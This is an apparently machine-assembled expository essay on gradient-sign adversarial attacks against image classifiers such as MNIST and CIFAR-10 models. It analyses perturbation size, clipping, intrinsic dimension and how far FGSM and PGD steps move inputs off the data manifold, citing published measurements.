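# Perturbation size and the data manifold in gradient-sign attacks

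## The attack, its size and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true label is the same as before. Gradient-sign attacks, the simplest way to make one, shift every value of the input by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. An attacked photograph tends to look like the original with faint noise added, but the classifier may label it as something quite different with high confidence. The attacker chooses the size of the shift, which limits how far the input can move and affects whether the result still resembles something a camera or pen could have produced.

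### From the loss to the attack

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image, n is the number of pixels, and for a colour image it is three times that. Much of the work in this area uses two small datasets. MNIST consists of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes, so n = 3,072. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white unless stated otherwise.

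The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with internal parameters θ does on an input x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss while the data stay fixed, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient for both. The input gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per input value. For an image, a positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that slightly darkening it would.

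Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack that keeps only the signs of those entries, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The number ε is the largest change that the attack may make to any single input value. Under this limit, the attack uses only the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes, because the sign step gives the largest possible increase in a linear approximation of the loss. For a small step η, the loss changes by about g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, where g is the gradient. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when ηᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, and the total increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

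The sign step does not point along the gradient, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry moves by the same amount, however much it affects the loss. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives the cosine of the angle between the two directions as the sum of the absolute gradient entries, divided by the product of the gradient's length and the square root of the number of non-zero entries. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the angle about 37 degrees. The angle is wider when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels.

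Using a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a plain linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a maxout neural network's to 89.4%. They attributed this to many tiny changes adding up inside a model that behaves almost linearly.

A single step trades closeness for speed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, it makes no attempt to find the nearest adversarial example. The natural refinement is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test:

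$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. They started each run from a random point within ε of the original image. On MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained against 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which makes ε 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale of 0 to 1.

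FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε. Under PGD with the same ε, a pixel can turn back when its gradient changes sign, so it may end up changed by less. A PGD example is therefore never further from the original than an image with every pixel changed by ε, and it is often closer, yet it usually does more damage. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and measured its accuracy at ε = 8 as 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

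### Budget and displacement

The budget ε limits how much each pixel can change. The displacement is the straight-line distance that the whole input moves, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If all n values change by exactly ε, the displacement is ε√n. A very small budget can therefore allow a large displacement, and for the same budget the displacement grows with the number of pixels.

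| Input | Number of values n | Budget ε | Displacement without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28×28 | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST digit, 28×28 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Colour photograph, 224×224 | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| Colour photograph, 224×224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

In the fourth row, every value of a 224×224 photograph changes by one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The photograph still moves almost as far in Euclidean distance as a CIFAR-10 image does at its usual full perturbation budget.

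The Euclidean distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image is 28. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then label it correctly except by luck. Changing every pixel by 0.5 moves an image a distance of 14. The customary ε = 0.3 is already 60% of that limit.

Displacement does not determine how an image looks, either. The same researchers also tried attacks that limited displacement but not the change to each pixel, and judged that perturbations of length 4.5 on MNIST were large enough to confuse a person. A gradient-sign step at ε = 0.3 can be nearly twice as long. Yet the digits in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library (Inkawhich, 2018), remain legible at that ε, though the noise is obvious. The sign step spreads the change thinly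 over the whole image, while an attack with no per-pixel limit can concentrate it on the strokes that identify the digit.

All these figures leave out clipping. Pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the last line of the tutorial's attack forces every value back into that range. This matters a great deal on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, a background pixel at 0 moves to 0.3 if its gradient entry is positive. If the entry is negative, the formula gives −0.3 and clipping returns the pixel to 0, so it doesn't change. Similarly, an ink pixel at 1 can darken but cannot brighten.

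Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, ink or no ink, so nearly every pixel is at one end of the range. If the gradient signs split evenly and are independent of whether a pixel is ink, clipping cancels about half of the pixel changes and reduces the displacement from ε√n to about ε√(n/2). That is 2.0 instead of 2.8 at ε = 0.1, and 5.9 instead of 8.4 at ε = 0.3. Real gradients may not split this way, which is a reason to measure the displacement after clipping rather than compute it from ε.

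Clipping also changes the direction of the step. In the black background, it removes the downward changes and keeps the upward ones, so the background becomes slightly grey on average. An unclipped step with balanced signs would not have this effect. Clipping affects photographs much less, because most of their pixel values lie well inside the allowed range and the usual budget is small. For CIFAR-10, the size of the step should therefore usually be close to 1.74, except in images with overexposed skies or deep shadows.

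Values of ε can also be misleading because papers measure them on different scales. In their 2014 CIFAR-10 experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1, which looks three times as large as 8/255, but they applied it to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, not to raw pixels between 0 and 1. The ε = 0.007 that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon is also on the network's internal scale. Changing the scale affects the length of the step but not the sign of the gradient. Inkawhich's tutorial undoes the normalisation before taking the step, so its ε is in raw pixel units. On this scale, the tutorial's small MNIST network falls from 98.7% accuracy with no attack to 90.6% at ε = 0.1 and 16.5% at ε = 0.3.

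### The data manifold

Displacement is an input's distance from its starting point, not its distance from real data. An input can move a long way and still resemble real data. For example, a 1 might be drawn as a vertical bar one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Sliding the bar one pixel to the right turns twenty pixels from white to black and twenty from black to white, so the image moves a distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is more than twice the unclipped gradient-sign step at ε = 0.1, but the result is still an ordinary 1.

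The usual explanation for this is the manifold hypothesis. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, state it as the claim that many high-dimensional datasets lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold generalizes the idea of a smooth curve or surface. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the practical definition that around any point on the manifold, d coordinates are enough to specify a position, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, and n, the number of input values, is the ambient dimension. The codimension, n − d, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. At each point the manifold has a flat approximation, the tangent space, and any perturbation splits into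 a part along this space and a part at right angles to it.

All of this is literally true of some datasets. One is dSprites, which *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses as a test bed. It contains 64×64 images of a simple shape that varies in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The ambient dimension is 4,096, but four numbers specify any image of a given shape. Changing one of these numbers moves the image along the manifold, while changing pixels at random moves it off the manifold.

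The case for the manifold hypothesis is less direct for photographs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) repeat two standard arguments for it. First, slightly adjusting the brightness or contrast of any natural image produces a nearby image that is also natural. Second, random pixels almost never form a picture, so real images must occupy a tiny part of the space. They also call the hypothesis controversial and concede that nobody can be sure a given dataset resembles a sample from a manifold.

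*Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the manifold hypothesis is right that data are low-dimensional but wrong that they form a manifold, since most real data have branches and vary in dimension from place to place. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but are not a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes a milder correction, that image data form several disconnected pieces, each with its own dimension. This version suits classification well because different digits can lie on different pieces.

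The manifold hypothesis alone excludes no dataset. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points can be placed on some smooth closed two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion of the distances between them, provided that the surface may be as complicated as the data require. Every dataset is finite, so this result applies to all of them. The hypothesis restricts the data only if it also limits how sharply the manifold bends and how closely it approaches itself.

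The usual limit is the reach, the largest radius such that every point closer to the manifold than that has a single nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally near to every point on the circle. Beyond the reach, an image may have more than one nearest real image. The size of an attack therefore matters relative to the reach as well as in itself, but nobody has a dependable value of the reach for real image datasets.

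### How many dimensions real images have

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension mostly come from counting neighbours. In a flat patch of dimension d with evenly scattered points, the number of points within distance r of a given one grows like r to the power d. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a surface. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel turns this into a formula for each point x, where rⱼ is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour and k is the number of neighbours used:

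$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

In many dimensions, a point's k nearest neighbours tend to be at nearly the same distance, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate large. A variant called TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. Local principal component analysis (local PCA) instead takes a small neighbourhood, finds the directions in which the points spread out, and counts those whose spread exceeds a threshold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux report that a common threshold is 5% of the largest value, and found that this rule, though arbitrary, often beats more elaborate methods.

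*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) tabulates all three for the two datasets. The neighbour methods gave about 13 to 15 dimensions for MNIST and about 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues had obtained somewhat lower values with their version of the MLE. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) reports far higher values for MNIST, obtained with a different method.

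| Method and source | MNIST (784 inputs) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| MLE, 5 neighbours, Haldar and colleagues | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| TwoNN, Haldar and colleagues | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| Local PCA, Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |
| MLE, 3 to 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues | 7 to 13 | 13 to 26 |
| Diffusion model, Stanczuk and colleagues | 66 to 152, by digit | no estimate |

Local PCA even reverses the order, giving photographs of frogs and trucks a lower dimension than handwritten digits, which is hard to believe. In experiments by Stanczuk and colleagues, it overestimated the dimension of a single winding curve as 32 instead of 1, and underestimated that of a set of synthetic images as 18 instead of 100.

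The neighbour methods all tend to underestimate dimension, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Stanczuk and colleagues built two synthetic image sets with exactly 100 dimensions, and the MLE gave estimates between 34 and 40. Schulte and Rügamer found that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The estimate of 13 to 15 for MNIST is therefore best read as a lower bound.

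The diffusion estimate uses a generative network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, such a network moves a noisy image almost straight back toward the manifold. Stanczuk's group scattered many noisy copies around one image, collected the directions in which the network moved them, and counted how many were independent. That count is the codimension, and subtracting it from the dimension of the full image space gives d. On the two 100-dimensional test sets, the method returned 100 and 98. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, taking the highest value found for each digit. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a similar method and also got 66 for the digit 1, but only 104 for the 9, so even these estimates are uncertain.

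The disagreement over d makes little difference to the attack. The codimension of MNIST is 771 if d = 13 and 632 if d = 152, so at least four in five of the independent directions lead off the manifold. For CIFAR-10, the neighbour estimates imply that about 3,040 of the 3,072 directions lead off the manifold. If those estimates of d were too low by a factor of ten, about nine in ten directions would still do so.

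Nearly all the directions added by raising an image's resolution lead away from the data. When Haldar and colleagues rescaled photographs of dogs and churches from 64×64 to 320×320 pixels, the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of the data's intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. At a fixed ε, the same rescaling makes the unclipped displacement five times as long in Euclidean distance.

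### What happens as the budget grows

The data manifold is an idealisation. One can write it down for dSprites, but for real data, according to Koulakis and Seibold, the generating process is unknown, the intrinsic dimension is uncertain, and the sampling can be irregular. Researchers have only a finite set of images, such as the 60,000 in the MNIST training set, so any distance they report from the manifold is in practice a distance from those images or from a model fitted to them.

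As ε grows, an input might move straight off the data manifold, slide some way along it, as the bar did when it moved one pixel to the right, or leave the region of one class and come nearer to another. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that correct answers occur only on a "thin manifold" around the data, and that adversarial and meaningless inputs fill nearly all the rest of the space. They based this on a network's outputs as ε varied on a single image of a 4. Those outputs show where the classifier's answers change, but nobody had yet measured how far the perturbed image was from other 4s, or from any real digit.

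## How far a perturbation moves an input off the manifold

The distance from an input x′ to the data manifold M is the length of the shortest straight line from x′ to any point of M:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x', M) = \min_{y \in M} \lVert x' - y \rVert_2$$

The point y that gives the minimum is the projection of x′ onto the manifold. If an attack starts from an image x on the manifold, the distance cannot exceed the displacement, because x is one of the candidates for y. The distance can be far smaller, as with the one-pixel-wide bar that slid one pixel to the right, which has a displacement of 6.3 and a distance of zero.

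### The tube around the data

The tubular neighbourhood of radius r around a manifold is the set of all points within distance r of it. For a curve in ordinary space, this is a solid tube with the curve running down the middle. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines adversarial examples as points in the tube around one class's manifold that the classifier assigns to another class. The tube has the same dimension n as the input space, even if the manifold has fewer dimensions. FGSM with budget ε moves an input at most ε√n, so an example starting on the manifold stays within the tube of radius ε√n, but it may end up much closer to the manifold than that.

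Training images are a poor guide to where this tube lies. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a flat plane sampled on a grid just fine enough for balls of radius 1 around the samples to cover the plane. By their formula, those balls cover at most π/n of the radius-1 tube in n dimensions, which is less than 1% when n is 500. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer surface. A point there is almost 1 away from the plane, so a modest sideways offset from the nearest sample puts it outside that sample's ball. The distance to the nearest training image therefore overestimates the distance to the manifold, sometimes by a lot.

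### Tangent and normal parts

Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation, and let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space at x. The tangent part of the perturbation is Pδ, and the normal part is the remainder, δ − Pδ. The two are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared displacement:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert P\delta \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta - P\delta \rVert^2$$

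For dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, P can be calculated from four tangent vectors, which record how each pixel changes when the shape grows, turns, moves sideways or moves up by a tiny amount. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix A, then P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Nobody knows the tangent vectors for photographs, so researchers usually estimate them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. Changing one of these numbers by a small amount slightly changes the rebuilt image, and that change in the image serves as a tangent vector.

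Very close to x, the manifold nearly coincides with its tangent space, so the nearest point of the manifold to x′ is about x + Pδ, and the distance off the manifold is about the length of the normal part of δ. FGSM computes its sign pattern once, at x, and only scales it by ε, so doubling a small ε doubles the distance off the manifold. This still holds after clipping if every pixel of x is fully black or fully white, because each pixel then moves by the whole of ε or not at all. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so the pattern of its perturbation can change with ε, and the distance is only roughly proportional to ε.

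### Where the proportion breaks down

Two things can spoil the proportion at larger ε: the manifold may bend, and it may have other sheets nearby.

On a circle of radius R, a step of length t along the tangent ends √(R² + t²) − R from the circle, which is about t²/(2R) when t is small. If R is 10, a tangent step of 1 ends only 0.05 off the circle, but a step of 5 ends 1.18 off it. So a perturbation tangent to the manifold still leaves it, slowly at first and then faster. The manifold's reach τ limits this effect because, as *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes, the curvature is at most 1/τ. A short tangent component of length t therefore adds at most about t²/(2τ) to the distance from the manifold.

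When a purely normal step is shorter than the reach, the original image remains the nearest point on the manifold, so the distance to the manifold equals the length of the step. A longer step may end closer to another point on the manifold. On the circle of radius 10, an inward step of 10 reaches the centre, and a step of 15 ends only 5 from the opposite side.

Another sheet of the manifold has the same effect. PLANES, one of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test datasets, has two classes on parallel planes 2 apart, so the reach is 1. If an input on the first plane moves 1.5 straight toward the second, its distance to the nearest plane rises to 1 and then falls to 0.5, while its distance to its own class's plane keeps rising to 1.5.

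In high-dimensional space, a step from a real image x is unlikely to come near another sheet of the manifold unless it is directed there. Suppose another real image lies a distance D from x, and a random step of length r moves x to x′. The step is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the line between the two images, so x′ is about √(D² + r²) from the other image, which is more than its distance r from x. The original image can therefore remain the nearest real image to x′ even when r is well beyond the manifold's reach. An attack's step is chosen to increase the loss, but it does not necessarily lead toward real images of another class.

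The sliding bar shows how tightly image manifolds can bend. Sliding it one pixel moves the image by 6.3, and sliding it a second pixel moves the image by another 6.3, but the final image is still only 6.3 from the first. The three images form an equilateral triangle, so the path turns through 120 degrees at the middle one. Continuing in a straight line for the same distance would give one column of pixels the value 2 and another the value −1, both outside the valid range. The path bends more gently for thick or blurred strokes. Still, an unclipped gradient-sign step at ε = 0.3 on MNIST has a length of 8.4, so the flat approximation is not safe at that size for any part of the step that runs along the manifold.

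### What a random step would do

Before reading anything into the direction of an attack, one needs to know what a step with no aim would do. Take a random sign vector, in which every pixel goes up or down by ε on the toss of a coin. Along any fixed direction of unit length, its squared component averages ε². The tangent space contains d perpendicular directions and the normal space contains n − d, so the typical lengths are:

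$$\text{tangent part} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{normal part} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{n-d}$$

For MNIST with 15 intrinsic dimensions and ε = 0.1, the calculated perturbation moves an input 0.39 along the manifold and 2.77 off it. The table gives the same distances for other values of ε and other datasets, using intrinsic dimensions rounded from the published estimates.

| Data | Ambient dimension n | Assumed d | Budget ε | Along the manifold | Off the manifold |
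|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 8.32 |
| MNIST, highest estimate of d | 784 | 152 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 30 | 8/255 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| Dogs and churches, 64×64 | 12,288 | 21 | 8/255 | 0.14 | 3.47 |
| Dogs and churches, 320×320 | 307,200 | 23 | 8/255 | 0.15 | 17.4 |

The part of the step along the manifold depends only on ε and d, so raising the resolution of the dog and church photographs lengthens the part off the manifold and leaves the part along it almost unchanged. Even with the highest estimate of d for MNIST, which is ten times the usual one, the step goes twice as far off the manifold as along it.

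The tangent share of a vector is the length of its tangent part divided by its total length. For a random vector it is about √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the manifold and n is the dimension of the input space. For MNIST with a 15-dimensional manifold, this is 0.14, which puts the vector about 8 degrees from the normal space. Most random vectors have a share between 0.11 and 0.16, so being "almost perpendicular" to the manifold does not distinguish a perturbation from a random vector.

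Clipping changes this baseline. On an image of pure black and white, the clipped random step of length 2.0 at ε = 0.1 consists of a uniform loss of contrast and random noise, each of length 1.4. The loss of contrast is the same for every draw, so it doesn't behave like a random direction. Much of it greys background pixels that are black in nearly every digit, which takes the image off the manifold. The fair comparison for a clipped attack is a random sign vector clipped in the same way.

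### What taking the sign does to the direction

Many arguments about attacks concern the direction of the gradient, but FGSM moves along its signs. At the cosine of 0.80 for normally distributed gradient entries, a sign vector of length 1 is 0.80 of the gradient's direction plus 0.60 of some direction perpendicular to it. Suppose that the perpendicular remainder has no relation to the manifold. If the gradient's tangent share is a, the sign vector's share is roughly:

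$$\sqrt{0.64\,a^2 + 0.36\,\frac{d}{n}}$$

Taking the sign of the gradient lowers a high tangent share and raises a very low one. For example, a gradient exactly normal to the MNIST manifold would give a sign step with a tangent share of 0.08, which at ε = 0.1 would move the input 0.23 along the manifold.

At the opposite extreme, where the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, the sign step would still go about 1.7 off the manifold at ε = 0.1, out of a total of 2.8. No gradient with normally distributed entries could therefore keep FGSM near the data. Real gradients are often concentrated in fewer pixels, which lowers the cosine between the gradient and the sign step and makes the remainder larger. The formula is only approximate, though, because the remainder may have some relation to the manifold.

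### Measured distances

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured this distance on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew because they had built it. A program generates its 28×28 images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. For any image, one can search for the program settings that produce the letter closest to it.

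Stutz and colleagues attacked ordinary convolutional classifiers with a version of PGD at ε = 0.3. For each adversarial image, they then searched the manifold for the closest image of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the adversarial image's distance from the manifold was essentially the size of the perturbation. They concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

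Nobody knows the manifold for EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, so the researchers approximated it. For each adversarial image, they found its 50 nearest neighbours and used the flat space through those neighbours and the original image. They call this approximation crude, but the adversarial image's distance from it was again roughly equal to the length of the perturbation.

The result is a convincing measurement of how far these images moved off the data, but it is weak evidence about where the attack is aimed, because a random perturbation would move them nearly as far. With typeface and letter fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions, two each for shift and shear and one each for scale and rotation. A short random perturbation in 784 dimensions would move an image off this manifold by 99.6% of the perturbation's length. For a 50-dimensional flat space, the figure is 97%. Even a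 perturbation with a tangent share of 0.3, several times what chance gives on FONTS, would move the image off the manifold by 95% of its length, which is hard to distinguish from 100% on a histogram of distances.

The set-up also limits the result. The attack used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel, instead of plain sign steps. It stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, so the displacements were generally smaller than ε = 0.3 allows, and the experiment did not test full-size steps. Because the typeface was fixed, a closer letter in another typeface would not have counted, so the true distance to the whole FONTS manifold may be somewhat smaller than reported.

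### Measured angles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied the direction of adversarial perturbations. Their CIRCLES dataset has two classes on concentric circles of radius 1 and 3. The circles always lie in a plane, but the researchers placed that plane in spaces of increasing dimension, raising the codimension from 1 to 500 without changing the data. They trained a small network 20 times at each codimension, attacked it with ε = 1, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space. Between 88% and 97% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal space, and nearly all were within 20 degrees. They took this as evidence that adversarial perturbations are well aligned with the normal space.

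Random perturbations provide a baseline for these figures. Because the manifold is one-dimensional, a perturbation is within 10 degrees of the normal space when its component along the circle is less than sin 10°, or 0.17, of its length. In the plane, 11% of random perturbations meet this condition (10 of every 90 degrees). In high dimensions, almost all of them do, because the component along any one direction tends to be small relative to the perturbation's length.

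| Codimension | Measured within 10° | Random direction | Sign vectors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 500 | 93% | nearly 100% | 100% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations point off the manifold far more often than random directions would. At 100, the difference is slight. At 500, they do so less often than random directions would, since 7% of the perturbations missed the 10-degree band and only about 0.01% of random directions would miss it. The high-codimension figures don't support the claim, although they might seem to support it most strongly because real images have high codimension.

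The shortfall likely comes from how such a network learns. Every training point is zero in the extra dimensions, so training leaves the first-layer weights for those dimensions at their random starting values. Training does change the weights for the plane of the circles, and an imperfectly round decision boundary gives the gradient a component along the circle. If that component is large enough, it still noticeably affects the gradient's direction despite the hundreds of small random components in the extra dimensions.

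Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the attack FGSM "under" the L2 norm, but their appendix describes normalising the gradient and then taking as long a step as the budget allows. That step follows the gradient itself, not its signs, and the last column of the table confirms this. A sign vector in the plane can only point along one of the four diagonals, so it comes within 10 degrees of the circle's normal only near the four places where the normal is itself diagonal. Those regions make up 22% of the circle, so sign vectors could not produce the measured 88%. They could not produce the 97% at codimension 10 either.

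The experiment therefore shows that *gradients* tend to point off a densely sampled circle when there are few other directions. A gradient-sign perturbation for the same network in the plane would usually be more than 10 degrees from the normal direction. At codimension 100 and above, it would always be within 10 degrees of a normal direction, whatever the network had learned, because at most two of its many entries, all equal in magnitude, lie in the plane of the circle.

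In an appendix, the same researchers trained a network on PLANES to resist PGD and then attacked it. The single-step perturbations were all normal to the planes, while PGD, which takes repeated steps, moved inputs in both the normal and tangent directions. They suggest that the gradient points straight off the plane at the data but curves sideways just beyond it. A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the data, whereas PGD also follows the gradient off the plane.

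### How much of the gradient lies along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect the gradient to be normal to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero across the manifold. If the loss were exactly constant there, the gradient would have no component along the manifold.

A nearly constant loss along the manifold does not show that the gradient points mostly off it. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's. Its gradient is the gradient of −m multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ). When the classifier is confident, that factor is tiny, but it shrinks the gradient equally in every direction, so the tangent share stays the same. The factor doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. The tangent share depends on how much m varies along the manifold compared with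 off it, which has to be measured.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies along the data manifold. To get a manifold they knew exactly, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST and used it to generate a new dataset of 32×32 digits from lists of 10 numbers. The manifold therefore has dimension d = 10 in an input space of dimension n = 1,024, which gives a chance share of 0.10. For a standard network, the gradient of the predicted class's score had an average tangent share of 0.31, about three times chance, which is evidence against the idea that gradients avoid the manifold.

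The share was above chance on all six of their datasets, though sometimes by a smaller margin. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder encoded each image as 144 numbers, which puts chance at 0.22, and the gradients they showed in a user study averaged 0.27.

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the share during training on the generated digits. It began at chance level, rose quickly early on, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, prevented the fall and brought the final share to 0.68. They also proved that accuracy alone does not determine the share by constructing a classifier that makes no test errors even though nearly half of its gradients lie in the tangent space and nearly half are perpendicular to it.

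A share of 0.31 is compatible with a gradient that lies mostly off the manifold, because its square is 0.10, which leaves 90% of the gradient's squared length normal to the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) show in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random noise, this normal proportion equals the squared change in the classifier's output caused by the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the squared change caused by all of the noise. They point out that for larger noise the equivalence needs assumptions about how curved the manifold is.

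On the generated digits, the classifier is more sensitive to a typical direction along the manifold than to a typical direction off it. The 10 tangent directions account for 10% of the gradient's squared length and the 1,014 normal directions for the other 90%, so the slope along a typical tangent direction is about three times as steep as along a typical normal one. The gradient still points mostly off the manifold because there are about a hundred times as many normal directions.

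Later measurements on faces were closer to chance. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated tangent spaces with the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two ordinary face classifiers had average shares of about 0.15 and 0.18, only marginally above those of random vectors. In one series of models, rewarding a higher share during training raised it from 0.18 to 0.41, but test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%.

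The figures above describe gradients, but Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, measured adversarial perturbations themselves, for a standard network on CIFAR-10. The angle between the perturbation and the tangent space ranged from 57 to 81 degrees, with a mean of 74. At 74 degrees, the tangent component has 28% of the perturbation's length and the normal component has 96%.

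A random vector would make an angle of about 74 degrees with a tangent space of 230 dimensions, but 84 degrees with one of 30. The average of 74 degrees therefore shows that perturbations align with the manifold more than chance would predict only if the autoencoder gives the manifold fewer than 230 dimensions. Whatever the dimension, the average hides real differences between images. At 57 degrees, the component along the estimated manifold is more than half the length of the perturbation.

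*GeoDetect* (2026) examines the same split in embeddings, the lists of numbers that models trained on both pictures and text compute from an image. It reports that attacks shrink the tangent components of the embedding and enlarge the normal ones. Distances in embedding space do not convert into distances in pixel space.

At ε = 0.1, an unclipped sign step on the generated 32×32 digits has a length of 3.2 in pixel space. If the formula for sign vectors holds, a gradient share of 0.31 along the manifold becomes a step share of about 0.25, so the step moves the input 0.8 along the manifold and 3.1 off it. A random sign vector would move it 0.3 along and 3.2 off, and a step against the adversarially trained network would move it about 1.7 along and 2.7 off. What the network has learned can therefore change the distance along the manifold severalfold, but it changes the distance off the manifold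 by at most about a sixth.

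## Why a small step off the manifold can fool a classifier

Random noise moves an image almost as far off the data manifold as a gradient-sign attack with the same ε, but it changes a classifier's scores far less. Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to cause an error. Explaining adversarial examples requires showing why the scores change so steeply in some directions off the manifold, and preferably how large ε must be before the label changes.

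### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by the sign of the total. That total is the score, and its gradient is simply the list of weights, so a gradient-sign step moves it by

$$\varepsilon\left(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|\right) = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

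The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights. If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by εmn, which can be large even when ε is tiny. Under random noise, most of the terms cancel, so the typical change is only ε times the Euclidean length of w. For normally distributed weights on MNIST, the L1 norm is about 22 times that length. An attack at ε = 0.1 then moves the score as much as random noise would at ε = 2.2, which is more than the whole pixel range.

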